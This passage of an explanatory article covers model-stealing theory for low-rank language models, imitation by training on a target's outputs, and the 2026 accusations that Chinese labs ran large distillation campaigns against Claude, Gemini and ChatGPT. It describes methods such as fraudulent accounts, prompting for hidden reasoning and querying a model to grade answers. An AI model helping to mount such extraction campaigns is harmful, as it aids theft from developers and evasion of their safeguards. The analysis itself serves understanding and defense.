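| History | coffee | tea | juice | wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning I drink | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| In the evening I drink | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| At noon I drink | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
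| At eleven I drink | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |

The noon row is the average of the morning and evening rows, and the eleven o'clock row is three quarters morning and one quarter evening. The morning and evening rows are enough to generate the whole table, so its rank is 2. A copier who knows those two rows can complete a new row of this kind from a single entry. For example, if wine has a probability of 45% in the new row, the row must be one quarter morning and three quarters evening, so coffee has a probability of 20%.

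*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) applies this idea to whole texts of a fixed length T. For each t below T, a table has a row for every history of t tokens and a column for every continuation of T − t tokens. Each entry is the probability of the continuation given the history. A model has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S. S can be small even though the tables are enormous. For example, a hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model, moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. If it has S hidden states, its rank is at most S.

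Liu and Moitra prove that a copier can learn any model of rank S to within a total variation distance η, with probability at least 1 − η. The copier can submit any history and receives one random continuation of it, without any probabilities. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the vocabulary size.

For each length t, the method finds up to S base histories whose rows generate all the others. It estimates the next-token probabilities after each base history and works out how to express each base history plus one more token as a mixture of the base histories of length t + 1. The copy can then write a text while tracking only S mixing weights, such as ¾ and ¼ for eleven o'clock, which it updates after each token. Because the estimates are slightly wrong, repeated updates could make the errors grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra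 prevent this by solving an optimization problem at each step to correct the probabilities, which adds computation whenever the copy writes.

The copier's ability to choose the histories matters. Suppose a model generates texts of 100 random binary digits followed by a final digit. The final digit is 1 if an odd number of the digits in some secret group are 1, and 0 otherwise, but it is wrong 10% of the time. This model has rank 2, because the beginning of a text affects the rest only through whether the number of 1s in the group so far is odd or even. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find such a group from random texts when the texts are long. A copier who can choose the history can test one digit at a time, as with an ordinary parity rule, and can correct for the errors by repeating each query and taking the majority answer.

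The theorem doesn't show that anyone can steal a commercial chatbot with modest resources, because a polynomial bound can still be impractically large. The idealized copy stores up to S² mixing weights for every token at every position in the text. With S = 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is up to 50 billion numbers per position. The theorem also assumes that the model has low rank, and the argument so far gives no reason to think that modern models do.

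### Measurements of real models

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines five open models for a related structure, four with 1 to 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion. Its tables contain logits instead of probabilities. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. Each row represents a history, and each column represents a continuation plus one possible next token. A table of logits can have a low rank when the table of probabilities doesn't, so the theorem of Liu and Moitra doesn't apply directly.

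Tables with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations had approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues broke each table into patterns, ordered from most to least important, and found that the size of the i-th pattern fell roughly in proportion to i^(−α). If α is above ½, a fixed number of patterns achieves a given relative accuracy for a table of any size, but if it is below ½, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the table, which is infeasible for 10⁹⁴ texts. α was slightly above ½ for most of the trained models and about 0.536 for the largest. It was about 0.374 for one of the models before training, so training produces this low-rank structure.

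That is a narrow margin for an extrapolation from 10,000 histories to all possible texts, though α stayed about the same when the researchers shrank the tables.

The researchers also continued a text by combining the model's answers to nonsense prompts. The combined probabilities were closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. But the researchers first had to query the model about the original text to find the right combination, so the method can't yet reproduce answers that the copier can't get from the model itself.

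In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, the same researchers (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) prove that a copier who receives the logits for any history can efficiently learn a model whose logit tables are only approximately of low rank. The proof requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the permitted rank d rises, at about 1/d^C for some large constant C. In a model with about a billion weights, the measured error fell only as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes about 37% of the error, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. Real models therefore have the kind of structure the theorem assumes, but their error falls much more slowly than the proof requires.

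Golowich and colleagues demonstrated a simplified version of their algorithm on a model with about 8 million weights that writes children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and wrote readable sentences with some odd errors, such as a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". A low-rank copy can still be large. In the general form of such a model, each token has its own 4,000-by-4,000 table for updating the state, and a single table contains 16 million numbers, about twice the number of weights in the target.

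A table that covers only one token ahead is a special case. It has a low rank by design, because a language model computes all its next-token logits from one internal list of numbers that is much shorter than the vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used this fact to recover the last layer of a commercial model, though that layer can't generate text without the rest of the network.

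### Style and ability

In practice, people copy a language model by collecting its answers and training another language model on them. The second model has usually already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so unlike the copiers in the theorems, it doesn't start from nothing.

In an influential early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the copies' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks the data didn't cover well, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT. They had learned to answer in a confident, well-organized style without learning much of what ChatGPT knew. Imitation worked better when the researchers collected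 answers for one task and tested the copy on that task.

This fits the earlier results on where queries come from. Every answer ChatGPT gives is an example of how it lays out answers, so a few million tokens contain plenty of examples of its style but almost nothing about most individual facts. Style takes less information to describe than the rest of the policy, at least for a surrogate that can already write.

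The 2023 experiment's pessimistic conclusion about general imitation may no longer hold, because later copiers have had stronger models to start from and much more data. One company is accused of collecting 13 million exchanges. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, that is 13 billion tokens, almost 90 times the largest dataset in the experiment.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, three American companies published accusations that others had tried to copy their language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. It says it recognized the campaign in real time, and it attributes such attempts to unnamed private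 companies and researchers around the world.

OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on the same day, 12 February. According to The News, OpenAI accused employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek of writing code to collect outputs from American models and of disguising where their requests came from. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI describing a move from collecting reasoning to longer processes that also generate synthetic data, clean it and train on preferences between answers.

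Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with more detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two senators, which Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity up to August, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the main figures. The table lists the campaigns for which these accounts give both the number of exchanges and the abilities targeted:

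| Accused company | Month of report | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
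| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | reasoning |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, 22 April to 5 June and May to July, so adding them could count some traffic twice. They also involve very different numbers of accounts, almost 25,000 in the June letter and just over 3,500 in the September report. Exame reports that Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, and ThePrint reports that Anthropic had disrupted campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories in all.

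Some of this traffic may not have been for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar.

The evidence mostly concerns who sent the requests. Anthropic cites IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronized timing and, in Moonshot's case, request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, this is good evidence that MiniMax valued the answers, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

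The US government has endorsed the accusations. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. At least one claim in the document is hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

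The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and all three companies in Anthropic's February post had yet to reply to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* either. In that newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a standard technique across the industry and the accusations an attempt to hold back a competitor. China's government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and its June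 letter asked Congress to penalize the laboratories responsible. Its traffic figures are not wrong for that reason, but independent evidence would be useful.

### Which queries the copiers chose

Someone stealing a robot controller by querying it with unlabelled inputs may need millions of queries to find out which states matter. Relevant inputs for a language model are easy to find, because it is well known roughly what people ask chatbots. Copiers can also buy these inputs along with the model's answers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who give customers in China access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. They can afford this partly because they sell model developers logs of the customers' requests and Claude's answers. A buyer of such logs can't choose the queries, but gets a sample of real use without querying Claude.

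The earlier results also help explain the requests for reasoning. A chess network that copies only Stockfish's moves has to store the results of Stockfish's search in its weights. A language model that learns to write out intermediate steps can do some of the computation when it answers, so it may need to store less. Including the reasoning also means that each exchange reveals more about how the target reached its answer.

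DeepSeek's grading requests resemble DAgger, which queries the target in states that the copy reached. In reinforcement learning, the graded answers normally come from the model being trained. If DeepSeek used Claude this way, it got feedback on its own model's mistakes, which a collection of Claude's answers wouldn't provide. This kind of training teaches a model to write answers that Claude grades highly, which can differ from the answers Claude would write.

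Most of the campaigns focused on a few abilities, which fits the 2023 finding that narrow imitation works better than general imitation. Coding has the further advantage that a copier can often run the code and discard what fails. Such a copier wants high return and has no reason to copy the target's bugs.

### Benchmark scores and agreement

None of these volumes measures how closely a copy resembles Claude or Gemini. Fox News reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the copiers' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but that the company could not precisely quantify them. A White House memo in April made the more careful claim that distilled products can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

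A benchmark score is a kind of return. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. They could give matching answers to all 100 questions, or to only 40 if they never miss the same question. Only comparing their answers to the same prompts can distinguish these cases.

Two language models can agree closely without one having copied the other. Models trained separately on similar text will often predict the same next token, and almost any competent model will say that Paris is the capital of France. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem for cart-pole by comparing their copy with a policy they had trained separately by the same method. For language models, shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, although two models can also learn the same mistake from the same web page.

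Agreement on single tokens is also a poor measure of agreement on whole answers. At 99% agreement per token, with independent errors, a copy reproduces a 500-token answer exactly in only 0.7% of cases. Many of the other answers may be just as good, or differ only in wording. Someone who uses the copy to explain the target's behaviour or predict what it will do next needs some measure of whether the differences change the meaning, while a company that wants a cheaper coding assistant doesn't.

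The companies have little reason to measure how faithfully a model copies Claude. To ban an account, Anthropic needs to know who is using it and for what, and a competitor's strong product does the same commercial harm whether or not its answers match Claude's. Outsiders could measure it, because many leading Chinese models have public weights. They could give the same new prompts to Claude and to versions of Qwen from before and after the alleged campaign, and check whether Qwen's answers moved closer to Claude's than to those of other American models. Alibaba may have changed other things between versions, so a cleaner test would be to train two copies of one open model, one on Claude's answers and the other on the same number of answers from another source.
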